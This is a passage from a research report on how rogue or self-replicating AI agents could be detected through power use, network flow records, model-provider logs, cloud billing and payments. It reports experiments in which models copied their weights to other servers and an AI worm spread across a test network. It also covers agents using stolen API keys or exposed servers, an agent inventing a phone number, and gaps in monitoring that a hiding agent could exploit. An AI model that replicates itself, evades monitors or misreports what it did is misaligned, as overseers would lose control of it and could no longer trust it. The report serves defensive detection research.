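The hidden task in the experiment was training rather than inference, so the results don't directly measure how well the method would find a silent agent. The monitor did flag every sample of prompt reading when the recordings left that stage out, which suggests that it can recognise an unfamiliar stage of inference. But every AI task used the same small model, with 168 million parameters, so it is still unknown whether a probe could pick out an agent's model on a server that already runs a similar one.

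### How utilities find illegal mines

Electricity companies already look for one kind of hidden computing, cryptocurrency mining on stolen power. The miners usually connect ahead of the meter or tamper with it, so the utility delivers more electricity to an area than its customers' meters record. Every grid loses some electricity, but inspectors can start with a street where the gap is unusually large.

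Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, identified 13,827 premises that used stolen power for cryptocurrency mining between 2020 and August 2025. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports losses of 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion. The utility has since adopted smart-meter monitoring and a database of suspect premises. The thefts have continued, and a deputy energy minister estimated the annual loss at 700 million ringgit in Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026). Inspectors have found mines in homes and businesses.

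Heat and noise also lead investigators to mines. In *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid*, Weeks, Chan and Ismail describe drones that search rows of shops and abandoned houses for unexpected warmth. Police follow with handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Some residents complained of strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings meant to cover the sound of the machines. Abandoned houses are good targets for thermal cameras because nothing inside should be warm.

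These cases involve much more electricity than one agent would use. The Malaysian losses average about $80,000 per site, while the example agent would use around $350 of electricity in a year at 10 cents per kWh. Electricity companies also find other large hidden loads, such as cannabis farms. Triguero (2026), in *Spanish energy operator Endesa catches 29 cannabis farms in Malaga province*, reports that the farms were stealing as much electricity as 10,000 households use. That is about 345 households' use per farm, compared with about one household's use for the example agent.

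Electricity theft also exposes many cryptocurrency mines, and mining is legal in Malaysia for those who pay for their electricity and pay their taxes. An agent on someone else's computer uses electricity that passes through the owner's meter as usual. The utility would charge for all the electricity it supplied, so only the owner would have a reason to question the bill.

A meter that takes frequent readings could also distinguish a miner's steady load from an agent's bursts. If the meter only recorded a total every half hour, each reading would cover more than 60 of the example agent's 29-second cycles, and the agent would look like a small constant load.

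### Coarse meters and shared loads

Many household smart meters record a total only every 15 or 30 minutes. At full power, the example agent adds 0.2 kWh to each half-hour reading, about as much as a 3-kilowatt kettle running for four minutes. One such increase would be weak evidence of an agent, but the same increase in every half hour of every night would be harder to explain by ordinary use. A new freezer, a heater or an authorised computing job could still cause it.

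A data centre's demand normally varies by far more than one agent consumes. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes how inference load rises and falls at random with users' requests. A thousand copies of the example agent, at 400 watts each, would add only 0.4% to the load of a 100-megawatt site. A site meter is therefore of little use for finding an agent unless the agent's power use has a distinctive rhythm.

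During a large training run, thousands of GPUs compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that took at least two readings a second in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The simulation treated inference as innocent background without this rhythm, so the method would not pick out an agent that only runs a model.

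Thermal cameras could in principle show more detail. *ThermWare* (2023) proposes detecting malware by pointing one at a circuit and tracking how the temperatures of different parts of the chip change. This requires a clear view of the circuit, but a data-centre GPU sits under a heat sink. From outside a building, a camera can show only that something inside is warm.

Even a perfect measurement of a single GPU's energy use isn't enough to determine how much computing took place. On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that one arithmetic operation could use from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of that range came from the precision of the numbers, and their values accounted for a further factor of almost two. The number of operations performed with the same energy could therefore vary by a factor of about 25. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal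 to 116% of what the GPU could do at its declared precision, because the hidden work might use a faster number format.

That worst case assumes an operator who controls all the work on the machine and is trying to deceive an inspector. The owner of a GPU that should be idle only has to notice that it is drawing 400 watts instead of less than 100.

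## Network traffic from copying and spreading

An agent with no operator may still use the network to look for other machines, copy its weights to them, download software and exchange messages with its own copies. A network manager can record much of this traffic from outside the machine, where an agent that controls the machine can't edit the records. But the purpose of the traffic is hard to infer from these records, and AI developers and backup systems produce similar traffic every day.

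### What a network manager can record

A flow record summarises an exchange between two machines. Networks carry data in small units called packets, and a router groups those that share the same addresses, protocol and ports (numbers that distinguish the services on a machine). For each group, it stores the start and end times and the number of packets and bytes. It does not store the contents, so encryption barely affects the record.

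Many busy routers examine only a sample of packets. With 1,460 bytes of data in each packet, the example agent's 54 gigabytes of weights fill about 37 million packets. A router that samples one packet in 1,000 would examine about 37,000 of them, enough to estimate the size of the transfer to within about 1%. The same router could easily miss a search for other machines. If an agent sent one packet to each of 254 addresses, the router would have a 22% chance of sampling at least one of those packets.

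Two machines on the same switch can exchange data without any of it passing through the router that records flows. An organisation that records flows only at its internet connection would therefore not see an agent copying itself from one office computer to another.

Name lookups can identify the service a machine contacts. Before a machine connects to a website by name, it usually asks a DNS server for the address, and the server can log which machine asked, for what name and when. The log doesn't show how much data followed, but a network manager can match it with flow records to find out. A lookup of a model-sharing site followed by 54 gigabytes of incoming data is good evidence of a model download. The log misses connections from machines that already have the numeric address, and from browsers that encrypt their lookups and send them to an outside service, as some do.

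Sensors on unused addresses record attempts to contact machines that don't exist. On an office network with 254 addresses and 33 machines, an agent that tried addresses at random would have less than a 2% chance of reaching real machines on both of its first two attempts. A sensor on 16.8 million public internet addresses covers one in 256 addresses in IPv4, the older and still common numbering system. It would have a 98% chance of receiving at least one of 1,000 random attempts.

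Public sensors receive constant traffic from old malware, researchers and companies that catalogue internet devices, so a single scan is weak evidence of an AI agent. A sensor at an unused address on an office network is more informative because little legitimate traffic goes there. Its false alarms can come from inventory software or from computers trying to reach a printer that has been removed.

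| Activity | Flow records | Name lookups | Sensors on unused addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding machines | Many short connections from one machine, most without a reply | Usually few | Attempts to reach empty addresses |
| Copying weights to another machine | One or more large transfers between the two | Often none | Nothing |
| Downloading weights or software | Large incoming transfers | Names of model-sharing sites and software sources | Nothing |
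| Linking copies | Small, repeated exchanges between machines that may have had no earlier contact | Often none | Usually nothing |

### How long it takes to copy the weights

The shortest possible transfer time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the slowest link:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

The example agent's 54 gigabytes are 432 billion bits, which take 72 minutes to transfer at 100 megabits a second (Mbit/s) and 43 seconds at 10 gigabits a second (Gbit/s). Packet headers add about 5% to these times, and a slow disk or other traffic on the link can add much more.

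The table also gives times for other models. The 119-gigabyte model is the largest that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, used in its replication experiments. The last row is for a model with 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits each. Some frontier models may be larger, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

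| Weights | Size | 20 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4.5 GB | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 36 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Example agent's model, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 90 minutes | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Example agent's model, 16 bits | 54 GB | 6 hours | 72 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Palisade's largest model | 119 GB | 13 hours | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 95 seconds |
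| 5 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 5,000 GB | 23 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes |

Many ordinary transfers are as large as the example agent's. A one-terabyte nightly backup moves as much data as 18 copies of the weights, and some video games are over 100 gigabytes. The closest match is a researcher downloading the same model from a public site, because the file is identical.

The direction and destination of a transfer can help tell these cases apart. A backup usually goes to the same storage server at about the same time each night, and a model download comes in from a well-known site. A 54-gigabyte transfer from a payroll server to a computer it had never contacted would be odd, but the same transfer would be routine on a cluster where engineers move models between GPU servers all day.

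An alarm based on transfer size would also have to catch the 13.5-gigabyte version of the model, and more legitimate transfers would exceed that lower threshold. If one office computer in 200 sent that much to a new destination each day, a company with 1,000 computers would get five false alarms a day. The one-in-200 rate is hypothetical, and the replication experiments described below did not measure the real rate.

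### Palisade's chain of four servers

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could break into a server, copy a model and its control software there, and start the copy. They ran more than 1,000 experiments for Palisade, most between isolated containers on a GPU server. They counted a run as successful if the copied model answered requests.

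Some models often refused the task. The success rates below leave out those runs.

| Model directing the agent | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
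| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their developers hold the weights, so they copied the weights of the largest Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore show how well these models could install a different model, not how well they could escape.

Failed runs can leave as much traffic as successful ones, so a network manager could see a large transfer even when no second agent ran. In the Qwen and Claude runs, the weights reached the target in 115 runs, but only 66 of those produced a working copy. Qwen3.6-27B got its weights onto the target in 27 runs but failed to start the model in 11 of them.

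Qwen3.6-27B, the closest match to the example agent, ran on the same type of GPU. In another test, it started from a single prompt on a rented server in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each. If the agent transferred 54 gigabytes at each hop, the connections must have averaged at least 134 Mbit/s. The actual transfer rate would have been higher, because the 54 minutes also included breaking in and installing software.

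Each of the two middle servers received a full set of weights and sent the same amount of data to another machine within an hour or two, which would have left a distinctive pair of flow records. Ordinary servers that distribute models or pass on backups produce the same pattern, but it would be unusual for a small web server.

Air and colleagues list large file transfers and network scanning among the signals that could reveal such an agent. They also say detection would be difficult, partly because their agents used several different programs to copy the files. This variety is much less of a problem for flow records than for a monitor that looks for a particular program, because every method has to move the same weights and most used the same encrypted login service, SSH.

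In a smaller share of runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, and it happened most often with Opus 4.6. The target's flow records would then show a download from a popular site and no large transfer between the two machines. The agent also had to install vLLM, a program for running models. vLLM and its GPU libraries usually add several gigabytes of downloads.

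The speed of copying is a more serious difficulty. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median time to discover an intrusion is 14 days in Mandiant's latest figures. An automatic alarm could react much faster, but many routers issue a flow record only when a connection ends or after several minutes, so at 10 Gbit/s the weights would probably arrive before the alarm.

The experiment provides little evidence about how an agent would find machines. The prompt named the target, and a file on each rented server supplied the next address, so the agent did not need to search for it or look it up in DNS. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Each of their targets had one easily exploited flaw and no intrusion detection, and nobody was watching for the agent.

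### A worm that shares GPUs

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), working in Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere, tested an agent that had to find its own targets in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and imitations of small connected devices. They released the agent from a single machine, let it work for seven days without human help, then repeated the test 14 times.

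On average the agent gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations of copies. Growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the remaining machines became harder to break into. The agent spread to about three new machines a day, much more slowly than Palisade's chain, but it had to search the network and work out a different attack for each machine.

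Only five of the 33 machines had a GPU, and the rest could not run the model. The researchers designed the worm so that a copy on a machine without a GPU would send its reasoning requests to a GPU machine the worm had already taken over, and would switch to another if that one stopped responding. The worm therefore needed to transfer model weights only to GPU machines, so an alert for large transfers would have missed most of the spread even if it had worked perfectly.

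The reasoning requests would have left a small trace of a different kind. The example agent sends a 4,000-token prompt and receives a 300-token reply every 29 seconds. At about four bytes of text per token, each cycle sends 17 kilobytes across the network. That is about 51 megabytes a day, less than two minutes of high-definition video. This volume would be hard to notice, but an office printer or thermostat that contacted a GPU server 3,000 times a day would be strange. The copies also sent messages to share passwords they had found and to reserve targets so that two of them would not attack the same machine.

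The reasoning requests go to another infected machine inside the network, so a beacon detector that checks only traffic to outside addresses would miss them.

The main experiments did not fully reproduce this traffic. Because they had only 30 GPUs for several simultaneous runs, the researchers served all the reasoning from a shared pool. They tested separately whether the worm could set up its model on a newly captured GPU machine, which it did in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). The main runs may therefore overstate the speed of a worm that began with just one GPU.

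The agent's mistakes could be easier to notice than its copying. Only 44% of its attempts to break in succeeded. If each of the 23 machines captured in a typical week took one successful attempt, there would also be about 29 failures. Two-thirds of the failures involved badly formed attack code, which can cause errors in the target's logs. *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, from the technology consultancy Forrester, suggests that modern security controls could have detected the failed attempts.

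Guan and colleagues did not test this suggestion. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers deliberately left out features that would hide the worm and did not design it to reduce its network footprint. Their results show that such an agent can spread through a weak, undefended network, but they do not give a detection rate for it, and they provide even less evidence about a quieter agent.

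The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers did not trust its logs and checked each machine independently. They also put the traffic controls in the system that hosted the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach them. This second precaution supports the use of network records, because a company that collects flow records outside its servers also keeps them out of an agent's reach.

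### Cheap devices at home

Copying would be harder to monitor if agents could run on household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on nine types of hardware and found that it could get a model running on eight. The test covered installation but not spreading. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence.

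Nolan describes two further tests. In one, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which each cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. The model worked, but slowly. In the other, they set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted an agent on one of them. Of the freely downloadable models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger one, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman reported that stronger models could also complete the whole process in simplified tests. They estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

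A model split across many machines should produce far more local traffic than one running on a single machine. If the machines hold successive parts of the model, each one sends its intermediate results to the next for every token. Suppose there are 14 handovers per token, each carrying 3,000 numbers at 2 bytes each. That comes to 84 kilobytes per token, or about 360 megabytes for a single step with a 4,000-token prompt and a 300-token reply, which is about 20,000 times as much data as the text itself. This estimate depends on how the software divides the model.

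A home router could count these bytes, but most households don't keep flow records or look at them. The internet provider could see weights sent to another home but not traffic within the home, and 4.5 gigabytes sent over half an hour looks much like someone uploading videos.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. With a doubling time of three days, for example, one copy would become about 25 in two weeks and 1,000 in a month. They also expect such agents to rely on widely available, poorly secured devices, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Slow spread would give defenders more time, but many of these devices have no security team.

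Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' software launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He is right that this was not a realistic attack. The lack of passwords also makes the test a poor guide to network traces, because an agent trying to enter password-protected machines might make many failed login attempts before getting in.

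### Would a large transfer stand out?

Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that an AI model could copy itself around a company unnoticed. They argued that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, added that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm.

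The largest models would be hard to copy and run elsewhere. Moving 5 terabytes would fill a 100 Mbit/s connection for more than four days, and few machines could run the model when it arrived. These obstacles are smaller for the models that have actually copied themselves in experiments. The largest in Palisade's experiments was 119 gigabytes, and the example agent's weights are less than half that size.

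Copying is easier to notice on a slower network. A 100 Mbit/s connection can carry about 1.1 terabytes a day, so transferring the example agent's weights would use 5% of the connection's daily capacity and could slow it noticeably for over an hour. On a 10 Gbit/s link in a data centre, the same transfer would use 0.05% of the daily capacity, and a graph of total traffic might show a brief spike, if anything. A record of how much data each pair of machines exchanged would show the 54 gigabytes at any link speed.

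The experts' argument also assumes that someone is monitoring the network. SK Telecom noticed its intruder on the day it lost 9.82 gigabytes of data, but the size of the transfer was not what alerted the company. The example agent's weights are more than five times that size. The experts are probably right about an office network where someone compares each machine's traffic with its usual behaviour. Their argument is weaker for data centres that handle AI models, where an agent would also find the most GPUs.

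Some agents would not need to move weights. *personality self replicators*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, discusses agents that copy only their code and prompts. It notes that copying weights is difficult for current models, partly because the files are large and partly because some AI companies have started to guard against it. A hybrid agent's code and prompts might be a megabyte, which would cross a 100 Mbit/s connection in less than a tenth of a second. The new copy would then have to call an outside model.

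### Agents that stay on one machine

An agent that stays on one machine and runs its model there leaves none of these traces, except perhaps a flow record from when its weights were downloaded. Many organisations keep flow records for only about 90 days, and if the model was already on the machine for someone's legitimate work, there may be no unusual transfer to find.

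## Records kept by model providers, cloud hosts and payment firms

A hybrid agent sends every reasoning step to a model provider, and an agent on a rented machine needs an account with a cloud host and a way to pay. These companies keep records to bill their customers, and an agent that controls only its own machine can't edit those records. An agent that runs its own model on a captured machine isn't a customer of any of these companies.

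### One reasoning step and one rented machine

Suppose the example agent were a hybrid and got its 5 million output tokens a day from a commercial model. For each step, its program would send the provider a 4,000-token prompt and an API key, a long password that identifies the customer's account. The provider would check the key, run the model, return 300 tokens and add both token counts to the bill. The agent would make about 16,700 requests a day, or one every five seconds.

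If the agent runs its own model on a rented A100 GPU, someone, possibly the agent itself, has to open an account, give payment details and order the machine. The host assigns a machine and a network address, then counts the hours until the customer shuts it down. If the host bills by the hour, that makes 24 usage entries a day instead of 16,700, and none contains any of the agent's reasoning.

| Event | Typical record | Who holds it |
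|---|---|---|
| The agent's program writes a prompt | Prompt, tool commands and token counts, if the software keeps a log | Machine's owner |
| The program contacts the provider | Name lookup; time and size of the connection | Network manager |
| The provider accepts the request | Account, API key, source address, time, token counts | Model provider |
| The model replies | Text of the prompt and reply, unless logging is off | Model provider |
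| A customer opens a hosting account | Name, contact details, payment method | Cloud host |
| The host starts a machine | Machine type, network address, start time | Cloud host |
| The machine runs | Hours of use, traffic volume | Cloud host |
| A provider or host collects payment | Amount, date, payee, holder of the card or account | Payment firm |

An investigator can sometimes link these records. If a hybrid agent acts from a rented machine, the source address in the model provider's log belongs to the cloud host, which can look up who was renting that address at the time. The customer's payment may then lead to a bank that has checked someone's identity. But no single company has all of these records. The payment firm sees the charge but not what the customer did with the service, and the host doesn't normally see which programs its customers run.

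A model provider's records may be incomplete. Bollinger and colleagues report that some providers let business customers switch off the logging of prompts and replies, and will delete stored records on request. The provider would still need token counts for billing, but these give little information about what the agent was doing. Companies may also send their employees' requests through a gateway, a server that forwards them all under the company's account. The provider's records then show all the requests as coming from one customer, and only the gateway's log could show which person or program sent each one.

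### The case for watching model providers

A cybersecurity director interviewed for the Arcadia Impact study called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". According to the director, a frontier-capable model needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, or 72 or more for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Only a small number of providers therefore run frontier models, and an agent that relies on such a model has to use one of them for its reasoning.

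Bollinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect this dependence to grow. One interviewee said that the price of computer memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, which makes it more expensive to run models at home. Models' abilities also increasingly depend on longer reasoning during inference, so an agent might gain more from buying tokens than from stealing weights.

An agent that runs on a closed model depends on a particular provider because the model's developer keeps the weights private. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose weights are public. Eight GPUs fit in one server, and many companies and universities own such servers, so the number of GPUs a model needs doesn't by itself show that an agent depends on a provider.

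The Russian malware LAMEHUG got its commands from a language model. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which LAMEHUG reached through Hugging Face. At 16 bits each, the model's 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes and fit on one A100. The attackers could have hosted it themselves, but they used a provider. Their victims' computers probably couldn't have run it, so an agent that acts on ordinary office machines may need outside inference even when its model is fairly small.

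Small open models have also improved since the interviews. In Palisade's replication experiments, Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single A100, produced a working copy in a third of its runs. That model is well below the frontier, but a rogue agent doesn't need the best model if a weaker one can do the job. The director's argument still applies to work that only a closed frontier model can do, but it doesn't help find an agent that runs on an open model on hardware it has captured.

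### Finding one customer among many

Even when an agent does use a provider, someone has to pick out its requests. The study's summary says anyone can monitor this traffic without privileged access, which is hard to reconcile with the study's classification of network records as semi-open. The public cannot see requests leaving an organisation or reaching a provider. The study's table of traces rates the method's feasibility as only medium, and the authors note that the companies able to see this traffic are not the ones now monitoring for loss of control.

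Suppose a provider has a million accounts that run agents, one of which belongs to a rogue agent. A rule that flagged 0.1% of innocent accounts would produce about 1,000 false alarms for one correct one. These numbers are invented, but any rule that covers so many customers has this problem. Round-the-clock activity is a poor criterion because companies also run legitimate agents overnight. Bollinger and colleagues give it a low detection value.

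One interviewee, an AI security engineer, had spent years trying to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically. "We never really succeeded at that," the engineer said, adding that human-written signatures of known threats had worked better. There are few known cases of rogue agents to base signatures on.

The content of requests is more informative than their number. A machine learning engineer suggested checking an organisation's internal logs for changes in an agent's tool use, such as when a coding agent runs code continuously but saves less and less of its work. A provider could look for the same changes, since a hybrid agent's tool commands pass through the model, but only for customers who leave logging on. The study does not test either method.

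### Malware that asks four models

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), written for the security research group Cisco Talos, describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Once running, it needs no further commands from a person. It asks up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, to vote on its next action and takes the action with the most votes. Because the program depends on several providers, evidence of its activity can be spread among them.

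Each decision would create up to four sets of request records, held by companies in China, France and the United States. A provider could read the question and its own model's answer but could not see how the other models voted. Closing one account might not stop the program, because it can continue with the remaining models.

The design also has a weakness for whoever runs it, because unlike BPFDoor it contains a link to a paying customer. Development versions show that the author inserted the API keys while building the program, so each working copy would carry them. An analyst who found a copy could give the keys to the providers, which could look up the accounts and every request made with the keys.

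Fetterman has no confirmation that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM against a real target. The public version contains placeholder keys, so Talos worked out the voting system from the code and never observed a complete run. That version also contains a dummy webhook (an address to which a program can send data), which suggests that a working version might still report to its operator.

About a year after LAMEHUG appeared, Fetterman could identify only about nine named families of malware that used AI, some of them research demonstrations. A new Talos search tool then found about 20 more samples, according to TechSpot. This suggests that so few cases were known partly because nobody had looked for the right clues.

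### What the example agent would spend

Bollinger and colleagues put the cost of 5 million output tokens at about $75 a day, or $15 per million. This leaves out the prompts, which providers also charge for. If the agent took 16,700 steps a day and sent 4,000 tokens at each one, it would send 67 million input tokens a day. At a sixth of the output price, these would add about $167 and bring the total to around $240. The real total could be lower, because providers often discount repeated text and most of an agent's prompt is the same from one step to the next.

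Even $75 a day would be unusual on a private person's account. It comes to $2,250 a month, more than 100 times the price of a typical $20 chatbot subscription. The same spending would be easy to miss on a software company's account. If 200 programmers each used $10 of tokens a day, the agent would add less than 4% to the bill. The $10 is an assumption, and spending varies a lot between companies.

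Legitimate agents can cost as much. In CRUX, a research project that the study describes, an agent developed an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000, as much as 13 days of the example agent's output. Partway through, the CRUX agent reorganised its work and cut its running costs by a factor of ten without being asked. The same saving would reduce the example agent's cost from $75 to $7.50 a day. A spending alarm set for the higher spending would then miss the agent, even if it had cut its costs for reasons other than avoiding notice.

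Renting a GPU could be cheaper than buying tokens. A customer with $75 a day can rent one around the clock at up to $3.13 an hour, with no extra charge for prompts. A cloud host would have little reason to question the order, since renting one GPU is ordinary. A frontier model would need several GPUs and cost proportionally more.

### Stolen accounts

All these comparisons assume that the agent pays. Bollinger and colleagues warn against assuming this, because an agent could also use someone else's computing power. They list agents' finances among the subjects that most need research.

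Criminals already steal access to models, a practice called LLMjacking. They usually obtain an API key or another login credential, and the legitimate owner gets the bill. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before the thieves lost access.

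A jump of $100,000 in a day should be obvious to anyone who checks the account, as it would pay for the daily output of more than 1,300 example agents. Some losses still reached $1 million, which suggests that the victims checked too seldom or took too long to act. One example agent on a stolen key would need about 36 years to run up a $1 million bill. Google's cases are therefore little help in estimating how long such a small theft would last, and Google's investigators are also less likely to hear of small thefts.

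If an agent uses a stolen API key, the name and payment details on the account belong to the victim, and an investigator who traced the payments would arrive at an innocent company. The source address and content of the requests are more useful. A provider can notice when a key normally used by one office starts sending requests from an unfamiliar network, whatever the level of spending. Staff who travel or move their software to a new host would trigger the same alarm.

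A rogue agent inside an organisation might not need to steal anything. If it uses the account its deployer gave it, the key, address and payment are all genuine, and only the purpose of the requests is wrong.

### Exposed model servers

Some model servers require no key. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an attack program that searched the internet for publicly accessible models and used them to plan its next moves. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). At 300 tokens per action, 100,000 actions would use 30 million output tokens, worth $450 at the study's price. The servers' owners would pay for them, and the attackers would stay anonymous and avoid being banned by a provider.

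Symantec learned of the program because the program's operators sent their full instructions to a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so the report describes what the program was meant to do but not how well it worked. People directed the program, so it was not a rogue agent, but a rogue agent could also use the same open servers if it found them.

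Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the targets included companies' own model servers, hastily built test systems and gateways to paid accounts. Which records exist depends on the target. When the target is a gateway, the provider behind it still has a log and a bill. A company's own open server has no customer account or per-token charge, so the evidence is the server's log, its network traffic and the extra load on its processors.

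The captured request contained the program's entire working instructions, with about 74 tool definitions. The owner of a real server could have read all of it if the software logged the text of requests, but would have had to find it among many others. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, and most came from people or programs looking for model servers, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files.

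### Whether an agent could open its own account

Before these thefts became common, researchers asked whether an agent could obtain computing power as a customer. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) found no decisive barrier to agents earning money, acquiring hardware and multiplying on a large scale. METR estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the proceeds of business email compromise, a kind of payment fraud. Having no legal identity could make it harder for them to buy GPUs, but METR did not expect basic identity checks to stop them and noted that shops sell gaming GPUs to anyone. METR was describing sufficiently capable agents and did not claim that the models of 2024 were capable enough.

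The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested seven frontier models on the separate skills that replication would require. Its 20 groups of tasks include signing up for a simulated cloud account and copying weights to another server. In 15 of these groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had that chance in only 9.

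The models were good at navigating cloud hosts' websites, choosing a machine of a suitable size and paying in cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a simple simulated identity check, which asked for a photograph and a matching identity document. The institute concluded that agents would have serious trouble using the traditional financial system without human help, though it expected them to do much better on the identity check as image generation improved.

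METR considered future agents and the institute measured current ones, so they disagreed less than it might seem. Both assumed that agents would acquire resources largely by earning money or being given it. The cases of 2026 have made that route less important. Palisade's agents broke into servers and started models there without needing to open an account, and the thieves in Google's report used accounts whose owners the provider had already approved.

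Agents have also become better at ordinary paperwork. The CRUX agent received human help only once during the App Store process, and Bollinger and colleagues judge that even this was unnecessary. The agent also made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and nobody noticed until they read the logs afterwards. The details a customer types into a form are therefore weak evidence of who the customer is. But the case doesn't show that agents can now pass the institute's test, because a convincing identity document is much harder to produce than an invented phone number.

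### Identity rules for cloud customers

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for cloud hosts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Blank Rome, each company and each foreign reseller of its services would need a written identification programme. They would also have to report foreign customers known to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could restrict access for certain people or countries.

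AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, relies on a copy of the proposal from March 2025, when it had not become law. Even in force, the rule would have limited use against a rogue agent, because the identity requirement concerns foreign customers and the reporting requirement concerns training, which an agent that only runs a model does not do. The rule would also apply more clearly to a local agent's rented GPU than to a hybrid agent's purchases of tokens, since rented infrastructure is a different product from inference.

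Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres will presumably have to find out more about who their customers are and who owns them.

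The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access aims to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around export controls (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule may not cover an AI agent, since one rented GPU may be too little to count as significant and an agent has no headquarters. Better identity checks at sign-up would not reveal an agent that uses a stolen API key, because the customer on record is a real company that could pass any check.

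## How agents acting outside their limits were noticed

Most evidence on traces comes from laboratory tests and from malware that people directed. But in four incidents made public between December 2025 and September 2026, AI agents acted outside their limits on working networks, and published accounts describe how people noticed. When these agents broke into or out of a system, they used weak passwords, leaked credentials and software flaws, as human intruders do.

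The agents belonged to Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each developer was still running its model. The software around a model normally keeps a transcript of the model's reasoning, its commands and their results. A developer who reads the transcript can therefore see in detail what an agent did, even if the agent never reports to anyone.

### Firewall alerts during ROME's training

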